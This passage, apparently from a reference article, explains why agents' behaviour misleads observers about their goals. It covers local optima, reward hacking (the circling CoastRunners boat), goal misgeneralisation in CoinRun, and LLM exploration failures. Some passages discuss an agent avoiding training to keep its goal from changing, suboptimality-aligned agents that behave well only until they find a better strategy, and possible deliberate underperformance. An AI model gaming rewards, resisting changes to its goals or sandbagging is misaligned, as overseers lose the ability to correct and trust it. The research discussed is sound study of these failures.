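When a pit gives a reward of 5, walking to one is worth only about 4.0, because later rewards count for less and each step carries a small penalty. A pit is the better destination only if its reward exceeds 7.774, but the agent still learns to go to one. The nearest pit is four steps away and the goal is eight, and entering a pit ends the episode, so the agent rarely reaches the goal.

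In both cases, an observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the agent heads for the pit because the reward favours it. Jueng admits making this mistake about the pit worth 5, which he corrected by computing the best policy and comparing it with the agent's behaviour. He calls the agent's failure a local optimum. It also resembles the failure of the learner that recorded one payoff and never tried another route, because enough visits to the goal would correct the agent's estimates.

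This comparison settles whether the agent fell short on the training reward, but it needs a world small enough for someone to compute the best policy exactly. That is usually impossible for a walking robot or a video game. In those cases, finding any policy that earns clearly more reward shows that the agent fell short.

### The cheetah on its back

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only within a vertical plane, so it runs either forwards or backwards. Its reward is its velocity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a training run in which the robot learned to move along on its back.

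Irpan offered a "best guess" at how this happened. During early random movements, falling forwards earned more reward than standing still, so the robot learned to fall forwards consistently. One large burst of force then produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once the robot reliably ended up on its back, learning to push itself along in that position was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

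Someone who saw only the finished robot might think its designer had rewarded backflips, or that the robot was trying to be upside down. The reward function rules out the first idea because it depends on velocity, not posture. Irpan considered the behaviour a poor local optimum and distinguished it from reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unexpected way to earn more reward than the intended solution would.

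That diagnosis depends on upright running being faster, which Irpan assumed without giving speeds for either gait. It is very likely true, but if the robot's fastest available gait were moving on its back, it would resemble the agent that went to a pit worth 20, and the reward would be at fault. Irpan also reconstructed the stages from a single run.

The cheetah learned with Normalized Advantage Function, a relative of Q-learning, so the theorems about policy gradients do not apply to it directly. It was still vulnerable for the same reason, which Irpan identifies as the agent learning from data its current policy generates.

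His second example is a jointed arm that should have moved its tip to a target. Its reward depended on the distance to the target, with a small penalty for applying force. Its random initial parameters tended to produce the largest possible force at every joint, so the arm spun very fast. To do better, it had to take several exploratory steps in a row to stop the spinning, and in that run it never did. An observer might wrongly suppose that the arm had been rewarded for speed. The arm's difficulty is similar to the one in DeWeese and Qu's example, where a single departure from habit makes the result worse and only several in a row improve it.

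### Standing still in Pitfall

In the Atari game Pitfall, a character explores a jungle and collects treasure. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, while many actions lose a few points. Agents trained on the score learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start, and some algorithms scored no better than zero even after billions of frames of play.

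The designers rewarded such an agent for the game's score. Doing nothing scores zero, and wandering a little more usually loses points before it leads to any treasure, so standing still is a local optimum in practice, although a much better policy exists. An observer might instead conclude that the agent is trying to stay safe, or that its designers rewarded it for surviving.

Ecoffet and colleagues found such a policy with an algorithm called Go-Explore. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one of these situations, returns to it without random actions on the way, and explores from there, adding any new situations to the archive. After finding a high-scoring route, it trains a neural network to play that route reliably under varying conditions.

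The separate return step matters because most earlier algorithms added random actions throughout an episode. An agent that must repeat a long, precise sequence before exploring further will usually make a random mistake on the way. Go-Explore avoids this during its search by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which an animal or a physical robot cannot do.

The first version averaged 59,494 points on Pitfall when the researchers gave the search the character's position and room number. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet and colleagues raised this to 102,571, close to the maximum of 112,000. Without that information, the average was 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463. No earlier algorithm had scored above zero under the same test conditions.

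These results show that agents standing still were earning far less than the game allowed. They also make it unlikely that a neural network is unable to play the game well, because the network in the first version of Go-Explore did so from the screen image alone. The earlier agents lacked a way to find the better policy.

Pitfall is harder than a game in which rewards are merely rare. Ecoffet and colleagues call rewards sparse when an agent seldom receives any, and deceptive when following them leads it away from the best outcome. In one task with a simulated robot arm, rewards were sparse but not deceptive. The arm received a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf, and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, never earned one in a billion frames. PPO was searching a flat region, where every policy it tried scored the same. The networks trained with Go-Explore succeeded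 on 99 per cent of attempts.

### Robots in dead ends

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied small neural networks that drove simulated robots through a maze and were evolved instead of learning from reward. The ordinary method keeps and varies the networks whose robots come closest to the goal. This works badly when the route has to lead away from the goal before it leads back, because a robot that drives into a dead end beside the goal scores better than one that has covered most of the correct route but is still some distance away.

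Selection had favoured evolved robots that got close to the goal, but anyone who watched one drive repeatedly into the same dead end could reasonably suspect that something there attracted it. Reaching the goal would have earned the best possible score for closeness, so the robot was stuck by that standard as well as by the designers' intended objective.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with novelty search, which selects controllers whose behaviour differs from that of earlier ones, without regard to the goal. Reaching an old dead end earns nothing, so the search keeps moving into other parts of the maze. Novelty search produced robots that reached the goal after significantly fewer trials than the ordinary method. In the harder mazes, it succeeded on nearly every attempt, while selection for closeness almost always failed. It also evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further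 than those selected for walking.

The same kind of controller could therefore solve the maze, so neither its design nor the maze's layout explained the earlier failures. Lehman and Stanley blame the objective function, because it does not reward the intermediate steps that lead to the goal. They compare the problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together. They also caution that novelty search does not solve every problem, and a search for new behaviour could easily fail to find useful behaviours where useless ones vastly outnumber them.

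The successful robots would mislead an observer too. Novelty search never favoured controllers for being near the goal, but an observer who saw one of these robots drive straight through the maze to the goal would assume that its ancestors had been selected for getting there. Success at a task is better evidence of an agent's ability than of the objective that produced that ability.

### Was the reward ever the agent's goal?

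In all these cases, the training or selection process got stuck. Some AI safety researchers object to a further assumption that people often make without noticing, that the training reward is the agent's own goal. In their view, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to change the agent. It strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action, and that processing need not represent reward at all. An agent rewarded for leaving mazes has to distinguish exits from walls, but it can do so without any concept of reward.

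If they are right, the upside-down cheetah may have no goal at all. Training for velocity produced a set of movements, and the robot may not be trying to go fast, let alone trying and failing to run upright.

They support the view with a thought experiment in which an agent settles early on a poor solution, as in the cases above. Suppose training has rewarded an agent for collecting raspberries worth 1 each, and a new maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent keeps collecting raspberries and never enters the maze, it never receives the larger reward, so training never makes it more likely to seek blueberries. The policy with the highest reward is to fetch the blueberry, but the agent's own goal, if it has one, could still be raspberries. An agent that understood its own training might even stay out of the maze on purpose, to prevent its goal from changing.

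Critics answer that an agent able to foresee how the blueberry would affect its training could also foresee the reward, and a sensible planner would get it. Others reply that a planner judges outcomes by a learned estimate of value, which may still favour raspberries. Both sides were predicting the behaviour of hypothetical agents, so the example shows that an agent's goal could differ from its reward, but not how often this happens.

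The critics also make a more general argument about capable systems. An agent that understands the world well should earn more reward by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by merely trying to complete the task, at least wherever the two differ. Training selects for policies that earn more, so over time it should tend to produce agents that aim at reward. Defenders of the original view respond that trying to complete the task often earns just as much during training, in which case selection for reward would not favour either aim. They add that even if a policy would earn more, this does not explain how training would reach it through a series of small changes.

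The cases in this section support that last point, since learners repeatedly failed to reach policies that would have earned more reward. But they do not show that such failures are typical, and in many tasks training does find the policy that earns the most. The fact that a policy would earn more is still a reason to expect training to find it, but a weaker one when finding it requires actions that the agent has stopped taking.

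Natural selection is the most familiar comparison. It favoured people who left more descendants, yet people do not generally choose their actions to maximise how many they leave. Critics reply that many people strongly want healthy grandchildren, and that a human brain is not simply a machine trained on one reward. The comparison shows that selecting for a quantity need not produce an agent that aims at it, but it is little evidence about a particular robot.

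The argument about capable systems does not apply to the cheetah, which has nothing like a general understanding of its world. Its learning method estimates future reward and uses the estimates to choose forces, so reward has some role in how it moves. But the estimates come from past training. If an engineer reversed the reward and stopped training, the robot would keep pushing itself forwards on its back, just as the noughts-and-crosses player that looks up its moves in a table keeps making them after the rules change.

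An observer who says the cheetah wants to be upside down is making an unsupported inference, and so is an engineer who replies that it really wants to go fast. The engineer knows the training reward but would need separate evidence about the robot's own goal.

The difference could matter more in Pitfall. An agent that has repeatedly lost points and never found treasure has had no experience that would teach it to value treasure. If it has a goal at all, avoiding losses is a reasonable guess. The observer who called it cautious would then be right about the agent, but wrong to conclude that its designers had rewarded caution.

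## Boat-race and coin-collecting agents whose odd behaviour has other causes

The upside-down cheetah and the maze robots in dead ends would have scored higher by doing what their designers wanted. Two other well-known agents look just as stuck, but for different reasons. One steered a boat in circles instead of finishing a race, because circling earned more points. The other reliably collected a coin in training, where the coin was always in the same place, but ran past it when it was placed elsewhere.

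### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play for these points. They had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

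The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The boat scores more by staying in the lagoon than it would by racing properly, so the explanation for the cheetah, that it settled into a habit early in training and never discovered a better one, does not apply. Further exploration might lead the boat to the finishing line, but it would have no reason to keep going there because it would score less. An observer who assumed that the boat was doing the best it could would correctly infer that its reward favoured targets over finishing.

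DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides a learner towards the final outcome. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, which means that the designer assigns a number to every situation and rewards the agent for the change in that number at each step. Under such a scheme, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a boat that returns to where it started loses as much as it gained, so circling earns nothing. In CoastRunners, however, the targets reappear, so every circle earns more points.

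DeepMind also states that circling was the optimal policy given how points were awarded. OpenAI's scores show only that circling earns more points than human players do and more than finishing the course normally. A better way to collect targets may exist, in which case the boat was also at a local optimum of the score. But finding that better way would not make the boat race, so the designers would still need a different reward. Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the course.

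### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents whose reward was correct. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

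The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. In training they had reliably reached it, so they had not been stuck in a poor local optimum. Heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward on the training levels, so a wider search would not have favoured either.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2 per cent of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and moving it more often helped further. An earlier account by jbkjr and Langosco, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), drew a comment from a reader who took the chart to show that 2 per cent cut the failures to a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins rose. He guessed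 that the agents had learned the task was more complicated than running right, but were not yet good at it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment with ten random seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level scored nearly the same on test levels whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected it only by running into it. Agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. In the original experiment, the agents missed the moved coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

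It is less clear what the agents were heading for instead. Reaching the end wall and moving right both fit their behaviour in training. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall". But PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different things, so the agent as a whole may not have a single goal.

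The same failure can occur even when training contains evidence that distinguishes two goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gained 1 point for each apple it ate and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. A shielded agent destroyed any monster it met. In training, each episode lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been eating apples, although in training it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

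*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned on the original levels and then kept learning, without reward, on levels where the coin had been moved. It reportedly learned to go for the coin. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them had earned the reward, so the method must also rely on an assumption about which goal is more likely.

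Shah and colleagues caution that researchers designed many of these examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Defining the failure

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ that the system takes through its surroundings. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward R. The other is that it is a device d, a fixed rule that responds to what it observes without aiming at anything. Each explanation gets a probability that averages over the possible rewards or rules, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

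p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × P(R), summed over rewards R
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × P(d), summed over devices d

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in environments unlike those it was trained in, it earns little reward and p_agent exceeds p_device on average. The observer can then work out which rewards best explain the policy's path, much as Ada did in the two-junction maze.

Her answer depends on p(τ | R), the assumed link between a reward and behaviour. Langosco and colleagues mention a popular choice, the noisily optimal model applied to whole paths, which misled Ada. Another option they mention is the probability that a learning algorithm trained on R would produce the path. This is closer to Ben's approach and would allow for learners that get stuck, but they consider it too hard to compute in practice.

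They tested the definition on a small grid with paths they had constructed to imitate different failures. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that an agent had produced a path leading competently to where the goal had been in training, and about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The definition therefore works in a simple world with a short list of possible goals, but the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

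A stuck agent could also meet both formal conditions. A robot that always drove into the same dead end might continue to drive there competently, and score badly, if someone slightly altered the maze. Langosco and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the policy earned a high reward in training, but this assumption is not part of the formal definition, so anyone applying the definition also needs to check the training score.

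### Why failures of competence do not count

Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test. Its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. An agent that breaks down or acts at random does not qualify.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between a confused agent and a competent one with the wrong goal, using an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. It did far worse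 than an agent that does nothing or acts at random, which usually scores 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues separate the two failures partly because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than a confused one.

The distinction also matters for inferring goals from behaviour, because an agent that cannot reach the spheres gives no evidence of whether it would choose the right order if it could.

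Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if it would become good at the task with little tuning compared with learning from scratch. This definition gives no clear answer for stuck agents, because the result depends on which kind of tuning one allows. Further training on the same reward would leave the left-left learner where it was, but training it to imitate a few right-right trips could move it into the other basin.

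### The apparent goal and the agent's own

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. When training produces such a system, they call its internal objective the mesa-objective, which is one form an agent's own goal can take. They contrast the mesa-objective with the behavioural objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover.

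The two match most closely when the system is good at achieving its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues adopt that assumption when they describe training as two nested searches:

chosen system = the one whose policy earns the most training reward
that system's policy = the one that best achieves the system's own goal

Either search can get stuck. When the system's own planning does, its behaviour no longer reveals its goal.

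A different agent in the two-junction maze illustrates this. Suppose a trained planner's internal goal assigns 10 to right-right, 4 to left-left and 0 to mixed routes. Before each trip, the planner starts with the plan left-left, considers changing one turn at a time, and keeps any improvement. Changing either turn gives a mixed route, so it always goes left-left. An observer who assumes that it plans perfectly will infer that its goal ranks left-left highest, when it actually ranks right-right highest. Knowing how the agent plans would keep her from making this mistake.

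Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward that designers supply and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. They note that this gap can appear even when the supplied reward is correct, because training may stall or the agent may explore too little. They add that designers may have to adapt the reward to an agent's weaknesses instead of making it express only what people want. This is risky because extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best, as the boat race shows.

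### When a limitation makes an agent look better

An agent's limitations can also hide a bad goal. In what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment, the agent's goal differs from the training reward, but some error or limitation leads it to behave as the designers want during training.

One example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it completely, so it cleans the room and scores well. An observer who assumes that the robot is pursuing its goal as well as it can will conclude that its goal is a clean room. If the robot later learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning. Observers make the opposite mistake when they see a stuck agent with a good goal and conclude that its goal is bad. Both mistakes come from assuming that the agent is competent.

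An agent can also be limited by not having discovered a strategy, rather than by a false belief. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that can pursue its goal by a simple strategy that suits the designers or by a complicated one that does not. It behaves well until it has run long enough to discover the complicated strategy. Its early behaviour may resemble a local optimum, but finding the solution that is better by its own standard makes the outcome worse for the designers.

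Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from a robot that wants to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. The floor is the easiest source of dust in training, so the robot cleans it. If it later finds that a potted plant is an easier source, it will vacuum up the soil. This robot makes no mistake in training, because cleaning the floor is the best way to achieve its goal there. A person who saw only the training could not tell either robot from one that wanted clean floors. Both robots are hypothetical, and Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative.

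### Comparing the three causes

Sometimes even the developers cannot tell which cause is responsible. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, a language model, on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had seen few harmful questions in tuning and had learned to give informative answers whatever the question. But the raters who judged its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred this answer, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters were inconsistent on such questions, so the cause remains unclear.

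In the table, "more search" means trying a wider range of policies while keeping the reward and training situations the same. Training for longer may not get an agent out of a local optimum.

| Cause | Example | Training score | Test behaviour | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck search | Cheetah on its back | Lower than another available policy would earn | Usually the same poor solution as in training | Can find a policy that earns more and is closer to what the designers want |
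| Wrong reward | Boat in the lagoon | Higher than the intended behaviour would earn | The same unwanted behaviour as in training, still with a high score | Does not lead to the intended behaviour, and may find better ways to earn the wrong reward |
| Wrongly learned goal | CoinRun agent | High, because the learned and intended goals agree in training | Competent pursuit of the learned goal, with a low score where the two goals differ | Little or none, unless training includes situations that separate the goals |

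## Language models that choose greedily

An experimenter can tell a language model in one sentence what to maximise, as Herrnstein and colleagues told the people at their money machine. The model may still settle on an option that gives reasonably good rewards early on and never try others that give better ones. An observer who sees only its choices could easily mistake this for a preference.

### Buttons and early winners

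In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit tasks. A bandit task offers several options with unknown average payoffs, and the player learns about an option only by choosing it. In one version, they told the model it was in a room with coloured buttons and should maximise its total reward over 50 presses. Before each press, the model received a list of its earlier presses and their payoffs, and could write out some reasoning before naming a button. Its parameters stayed fixed during the game, so it could learn only from the list.

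Each button's average payoff was a random number between 0 and 1. In the main comparisons, individual payoffs varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1, so a button could easily take an early lead by luck. If two buttons paid 0.9 and 0.1 on average, one press of each would rank them in the wrong order about 29 per cent of the time.

With ten buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40 per cent of them on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter. Models of every size tried few new buttons after the tenth press. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent. In the paper's 2026 published version, Schmied and colleagues report the same biases in two other model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

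The amount of exploration also depended on how the researchers presented the task. When they replaced the coloured buttons with numbers, the largest model tried almost 90 per cent of the options when there were ten and 60 per cent when there were 20. This makes it hard to attribute its earlier behaviour to a fixed reluctance to try new things.

A model that tries only a few buttons can still do fairly well. If it tries four of the ten, it has at most a 40 per cent chance of finding the best one, but the best of four gives an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the best of ten. Exploring also uses up presses. Schmied and colleagues compared the models with upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard algorithm that favours options it has seldom tried. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB over 50 presses. The researchers attribute this to the short game, in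 which UCB has to use 20 presses to try each button once.

### Computing the rule without following it

UCB gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the worked examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote for training, the score is

score = average payoff so far + 1/√(number of presses)

A button that has averaged a reward of 1.13 over three presses scores 1.71, and one that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 1.04. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB tries every button before it repeats any.

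Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to write out this algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. They counted a calculation as correct if it put the right button first, and report that 87 per cent were correct, although the figures in their breakdown add up to about 90 per cent. According to that breakdown, the model pressed the top-scoring button after only 24 per cent of correct calculations, and pressed the best button it had already tried after 64 per cent.

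They call this a knowing-doing gap. Under their definitions, once the model has tried every button, pressing the best one tried counts as correct because it is also the best overall. Every choice in the 64 per cent therefore passed over an untried button that the model's own calculation had ranked higher.

The written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of the model's goal. The model computed the scores because its instructions required it to, and the computation often had little influence on which button it pressed.

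### Mistaking an early winner for a preference

Suppose the language model presses blue 40 times out of 50 and never presses red. Its choices show at most that blue looked better than the few other buttons it tried. But an observer who assumes its choices are noisily optimal will conclude that it values blue far above all nine other colours.

A model in this position lacks information, like the learner that recorded one payoff and never tried another route, and is not at a local optimum. Schmied and colleagues in effect tested this by making the models try every button once at the start of the game. Of all the changes they tested, this one improved performance most and brought the largest model close to UCB. A model that preferred a particular colour would have kept pressing it after seeing the other buttons' payoffs.

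The model also passed over untried buttons after calculating that it should press them, so lack of information can't fully explain its choices. Melioration in the Harvard game has two possible causes, too little evidence and the pull of the immediate payoff, and the largest Gemma model seems to have shown both. "Pull" is a loose term for what happens when a model doesn't act on its own calculation.

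The researchers could create an apparent preference in the smallest model by taking a short record of random presses and repeating its last entry up to 100 times. The model then chose the most frequent button in 96 per cent of cases, even though the record contained a better one. Each press adds another entry to the record, so a button that gets ahead early can stay ahead, just as a well-marked ant trail attracts more ants, which mark it further. The largest model chose the most frequent button in only 14 per cent of cases.

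Repeated games, like repeated trials with ant colonies, can show that behaviour depends on how a run starts. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds in each of 30 runs to delegate work to one of two peers. UCB mostly chose the better peer. The language models usually chose one peer nearly every time within a run, but not always the same peer across runs. They committed within the first few rounds, often to the worse peer, and did not reconsider. Anyone who watched a single run would see a steady preference, but another run might show the opposite one.

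*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models explored too little even when two options each gave a reward a quarter of the time, so a lasting bias towards one could not reflect a difference in reward. Making the models' outputs more random changed their observed behaviour, but underneath they still learned slowly and chose almost deterministically.

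### Training models to explore

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and choices, with the payoffs as the main reward. This is a policy-gradient method, so it can itself settle on a behaviour too early. After 10,000 updates the smallest model tried a smaller share of the buttons than before training, but after 30,000 the share was 12 percentage points higher than before training.

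Adding a reward of 1 the first time the model tried each button in a game further raised the share of buttons tried, from about 50 to 70 per cent. This bonus is larger than any button's average reward, so it could distort what the model learns. The risk is limited because the model can earn each bonus only once per game, unlike the rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners. The smallest model also came close to UCB's performance after training on records of UCB's choices, so it was able to carry out a better policy than the one it had found by itself.

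Reinforcement learning can also reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents could explore three environments for up to 100 steps without a task. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to complete tasks reduced its coverage of the things worth finding from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. A likely explanation is that developers typically optimise agents to finish a given task in as few interactions as possible, as *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out. An agent that explores little after such training may be doing what its training reward favoured, so an observer who concluded that it was aiming to finish quickly could be right, even if the user had wanted a thorough search.

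Other remedies do not change the model's parameters. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models also committed too early on three other interactive tasks, and that running several attempts in parallel or periodically summarising progress improved the results. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models but called for tests on the most capable ones. The 2026 studies show that the problem persists in models newer than Gemma 2, though results from small models and simple games are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

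### Ability left unused

A low score on a task may reflect a lack of ability, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove ability from the comparison. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

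The predicted score is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities, which the researchers measure separately. A result of 1 means the model did as well as predicted, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their four tasks, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time. In a separate test, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. In an invented example, random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers average 17.3 and the model's average 16.4. The model beats the random average by 1.4 centimetres and the simulated builder beats it by 2.3, so the model's goal-directedness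 is 1.4/2.3, or about 0.61.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without remeasuring. Urging a model to "really go for it" raised performance, but not to the predicted level. The length of the text they had to handle did not explain the models' shortfall.

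Such a shortfall shows that a model used an ability in one setting and not in another, but it does not identify another goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly. A model with such a goal would reasonably skip some measurements. But a model could skip them just as often from habit, or because it failed to connect the measurements with the final tower. The researchers checked the logs for this last problem and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. A model might also underperform deliberately, and readers could not tell this from the score alone.

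The maze from the first section shows how little we can infer about goals from this number. (Applying the measure to the maze is this reference's own work.) The left-left learner can make a right turn at either junction, so the predicted score is 10. Turning at random would earn 3.5 a trip on average, and the learner earns 4. Its goal-directedness towards the payoff is therefore 0.5/6.5, or about 0.08, although every adjustment it made raised that payoff. An agent that wanted to go left-left would get the same result.

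*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability. The agent it describes was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but coped with changes that did not affect difficulty. The researchers also used probes to try to recover information about the goal from the model's internal activity.

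### Consistent error and the wrong goal

A different way to study a model's failures is to ask whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times in most of their tests and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error due to variance error-incoherence. A value of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

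Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and safety questions. Errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more random ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

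That conclusion depends on their description of bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal". A critical essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a propensity to do something else. Its example comes from the paper's own experiments, in which the researchers trained models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smaller models eventually lost the correct path and stagnated, which made their errors less variable, but nothing suggests that they were aiming at some other point.

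This reference's own argument is that the objection applies to local optima. The left-left learner earns 4 on every trip when it could earn 10. Its squared error is 36, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. By Hägele and colleagues' description, it is consistently pursuing the wrong goal, but it reached this behaviour by increasing the correct payoff.

The result also depends on what the researcher repeats. If many learners start from random values of p, two in seven end at left-left and the rest at right-right. Across all learners, the squared error averages 10.3, of which 7.3 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 71 per cent. Hägele and colleagues ask one trained model the same questions repeatedly, without retraining it, so an accident during training counts as bias and an accident early in a conversation counts as variance. If a delegating agent settled on the better peer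 in half its runs and the worse one in the other half, half its squared error would count as variance, even though it kept to its choice within each run.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into two gaps, one between behaviour and the training objective and the other between the training objective and the intended one. This separates the boat in the lagoon, whose reward was wrong, from the cheetah on its back. But it groups the cheetah with the CoinRun agent, because both fall short of a correct training reward, although only the cheetah was stuck in a local optimum.

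If "goal" means whatever outcome a system consistently produces, the original description is defensible, but a bottle cap also has the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

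## Recovering the reward from local optimality or from the course of learning

An observer who doubts that an agent has found the best policy can still learn something about its reward by assuming less. She can assume only that no small change would improve the agent's behaviour, or she can watch the agent while it is still learning and ask which reward would explain the changes it makes. Either approach can avoid Ada's mistake in the two-junction maze, where she treated repeated left-left trips as evidence that left-left had the higher reward. However, part of the reward may stay unknown, or the observer may need to know how the agent learns.

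### A peak seen from close up

Levine and Koltun begin with the noisily optimal model applied to whole paths. Let u be the list of actions in a demonstrated path and r(u) the total reward along it. Then

P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ

where the integral covers every possible list of actions ũ. Because of this integral, the model expects a global optimum. If a much better path exists anywhere, the integral is very large and the demonstrated path becomes very improbable. The integral is also extremely slow to compute when the agent's situation has many dimensions.

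Levine and Koltun replace the reward inside the integral with an approximation that holds close to the demonstration:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

The gradient g lists how fast the total reward changes as each action changes. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how those rates change as the actions change. The raised T turns a column into a row, so each product is a single number. At the top of a smooth, rounded peak, g is zero and the curvature described by H is downwards in every direction.

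The term r(u) now appears both above and below the line, so it cancels. What remains below is the area under a bell curve, which has an exact formula. If d is the number of action values in the path,

P(u) ≈ exp(½gᵀH⁻¹g) × |−H|^½ × (2π)^(−d/2)

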